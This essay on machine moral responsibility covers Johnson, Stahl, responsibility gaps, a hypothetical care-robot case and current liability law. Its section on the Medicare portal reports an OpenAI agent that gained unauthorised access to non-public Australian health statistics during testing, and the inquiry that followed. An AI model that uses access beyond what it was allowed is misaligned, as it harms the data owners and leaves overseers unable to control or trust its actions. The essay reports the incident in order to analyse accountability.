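The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that a computer should be evaluated together with its designer and user, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023). In her view, computers are not moral agents, because they have no mental states and no freely chosen purposes. But they are not morally neutral either, because designers build their own intentions into a computer and users put those intentions into effect by using it. Johnson therefore calls computers moral entities.

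Suppose an inquiry at the care home finds that the designers let the number of calls influence the rounds, which favours people who ring a lot. The robot used the call counts to make a schedule that put a quiet woman last. The manager had switched off the alert for late visits because it sounded all day. If any one of these things had not happened, the woman would probably have had help sooner. An inquiry that examined only the robot would have it retrained and leave the alert off.

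Johnson could argue that the robot's schedule reflects its designers' intentions even though nobody intended it to neglect quiet residents, because they intended it to learn from calls and it did. This is a good argument for the care robot, but it becomes weaker the further a machine's behaviour departs from anything its designers had in mind.

Her approach also does not determine how much each party owes. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced the accidents to software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and weak follow-up of earlier reports. They found it hard to blame any one person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

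When responsibility is this unclear, people may blame whoever was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the care home, that person would probably be the nurse, who had no control over the robot's schedule. Johnson's approach would help protect her, because it requires the inquiry to examine the designers and the manager too.

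### Quasi-responsibility

In *Responsible computers?* (2006), Stahl argues that people may hold the machine itself responsible, but only in a limited sense he calls quasi-responsibility.

1. Responsibility is something that people ascribe. They connect a subject, such as a nurse, with an outcome, such as an injury, and usually attach a reward or punishment.
2. They do this to bring about results that society wants, mainly by deterring bad behaviour.
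3. The usual conditions for responsibility, such as knowledge, freedom and emotion, matter because they enable the ascription to have those results.
4. So if ascribing responsibility to a computer has good results, people may do it without asking whether the computer meets these conditions.
5. This leaves out much of what people normally mean by responsibility, so it should have a different name.

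Stahl recognises that the benefits of treating a computer as responsible do not show that it is responsible. The term "quasi-responsible" partly avoids this mistake, because applying it to the care robot makes no claim about the robot's mind. Stahl's quasi-responsibility depends on what ascribing it achieves, whereas Coeckelbergh based virtual responsibility on a machine's appearance.

It is less clear what sanctioning a computer achieves. Stahl accepts that computers feel no fear, so threats cannot deter them the way they deter people. His sanctions include moral blame, financial liability and a ban on using the system, which he compares to a death sentence. He admits that these sanctions would eventually affect people, such as owners who lost money or users who lost a tool.

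Stahl's objection to simply holding the people responsible is that nobody may know how to divide the responsibility among them. His example is the planning software of a large multinational company, which may incorporate centuries of human work and adapt in ways that are hard to predict. Quasi-responsibility would let society act against the software without first identifying a programmer at fault. Stahl calls this a "mid-range" solution because it falls between blaming individuals and trying to reform society as a whole.

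In the care home, this might mean banning the robot and compensating the resident from money set aside for claims against it. But a product recall could remove every robot of the same model, and compulsory insurance could pay the resident, without anyone having to decide who was at fault. To be useful, quasi-responsibility has to add something that recalls and insurance don't already provide.

Making a robot itself liable might give an injured resident something to sue. In maritime law, a claimant can sometimes sue a ship itself, and the court can seize and sell it even if the owner is abroad. A similar rule for robots would help if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt. But a second-hand robot might sell for less than the resident's hospital bill, so she would be better off with insurance.

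Holding the robot responsible could also express condemnation, which a recall notice does not. Some people may want that, although most people Lima and colleagues surveyed did not expect punishing a machine to achieve retribution. Condemning the robot could also make things worse, because if the manager announces that the robot was to blame and has been scrapped, the daughter may stop asking why the alert was off.

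Stahl wants to prevent this. He writes that quasi-responsibility should not generally excuse people, and that society should set up institutions to hold designers, programmers, managers and users accountable as well. But if the home had such institutions, they would find out about the alert and make sure somebody turned it back on. Calling the robot quasi-responsible might start an investigation sooner, but otherwise seems to add little to insurance and recall.

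### Denying that there is a gap

Some philosophers think the responsibility gap does not exist, or need not arise. Lima and colleagues summarise several of their arguments. Daniel Tigard argues in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" that responsibility takes several forms and is flexible enough to cover new technologies. Henrik Sætra argues that people who choose to deploy systems they neither understand nor control are responsible because they made that choice. Johnson argued in 2015 that gaps will arise only if designers allow them to, and that designers should take responsibility for what they make.

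The most direct way to defend this position is to reject claim 2 as it stands. A driver may be too drunk to control his car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven use this example to explain what they call tracing. An outcome must be traceable to earlier human decisions, and at least one person must have had enough knowledge and moral awareness to be a fair target for complaints about the system.

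The care robot's manufacturer could have predicted that a robot that learned from calls would sometimes neglect people who didn't ring, even though it could not have predicted that this woman would wait seventy minutes that afternoon. It could have made the robot alert a nurse after any wait of twenty minutes, with no way for managers to switch the alert off. If it failed to do so, it was negligent in a familiar way, and the robot's ability to learn is no excuse. Matthias allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers about the dangers of a learning lift, but he adds that there may have been no safer alternative, whereas the care robot's manufacturer had one in the twenty-minute alert.

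Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone took proper care. Suppose the manufacturer had set the limit and tested the robot for years, and long waits after falls had become much rarer since the home bought it. Then two faults that nobody could reasonably have expected occurred together, and the alert failed. Unlike the drunk driver, the people who deployed the robot did nothing wrong. Similarly, a surgeon who knows the risks of a sensible operation and recommends it is not to blame if the patient dies from a rare complication.

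But the surgeon still owes the family an account of what happened, even though she wasn't at fault. Similarly, the manufacturer and the care home can owe the resident an explanation, compensation and a safer robot without deserving blame for her injury.

This removes much of the puzzle. Claim 1 is plausible if "answer for it" means explaining and making amends, but less so if it means taking the blame. Claim 2 is plausible about blame but not about explaining and making amends. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly distinguish several responsibility gaps, including one in blame and another in what they call active responsibility, people's duty to see that the systems they design or use do as little harm as possible. In the case of the two unforeseeable faults, there may be nobody to blame, but someone can still answer to the resident. Whether anyone does depends on the organisations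 accepting that they owe her an answer.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI gained unauthorised access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that, according to OpenAI, the company was evaluating an unreleased model at the time and the model accessed no personal health records. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address.

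On 6 October a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He began by apologising, telling the committee, "Our response here was not good enough." Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to appear. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had contacted their technical counterparts.

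Much of what Kwon apologised for was human conduct. The agent did not decide to wait until September, so the delay involves no responsibility gap. The breach itself is closer to Matthias's examples, because Kwon described it as accidental, but he did not use that as an excuse. He said it should not have happened, and that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies those affected even before it has all the facts. OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

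If the committee had been able to question the agent instead, the agent might have given an accurate account of what it did, and it could certainly have produced an apology. But it could not have committed OpenAI to reporting the next breach sooner, changed how the company tests its models, or paid for any damage.

A junior engineer couldn't have done those things either, because she would have lacked the authority, but the committee could have asked her why she hadn't spoken up and blamed her if she had no good reason. If premise 2 of the central argument is true of the agent, the committee could not have held it to account this way. Its answers would have been evidence about the breach, much like the records on OpenAI's computers, and the committee would still have needed to question someone from the company.

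Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it. People cannot ask for an explanation of something they don't know about. The same problem arises in a care home, where a resident with dementia may not remember how long she lay on the floor. The Australian government is considering requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI has said it would welcome this.

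### What the law requires

Current law places duties on the people and organisations that make and use machines. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for injuries caused by defects in their products, even if they were not negligent. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. The care robot's manufacturer therefore could not escape liability merely by showing that the robot had learned its schedule in the home. The EU's AI Act also assigns its duties to those who supply and use AI systems, not to the systems.

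Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system have been barred from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, so Matthias's problem can still arise in court.

Criminal law is harder to apply to machines because it normally punishes only those who are culpable. *'Hard AI Crime'* argues that some advanced AI agents could plausibly commit the physical act required for a crime and even have the intent. This would not be enough to convict them, because criminal responsibility also requires the capacities of a moral agent. In the Medicare case, the Australian government is considering whether the breach broke any laws.

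A few governments have considered whether a machine could be a legal person, an entity that can have legal rights and duties. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against the idea, and some critics feared that companies would use electronic persons to avoid liability. The EU did not adopt the idea.

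Some American states have since ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024, which forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood. These laws apply regardless of what a machine can do, so they do not settle whether a robot could be a moral agent. In Idaho, the resident's daughter could not sue the robot, and the personhood law does not specify whom she could sue instead. She would have to rely on the ordinary rules about negligence and defective products, and on the home having recorded when the robot arrived.
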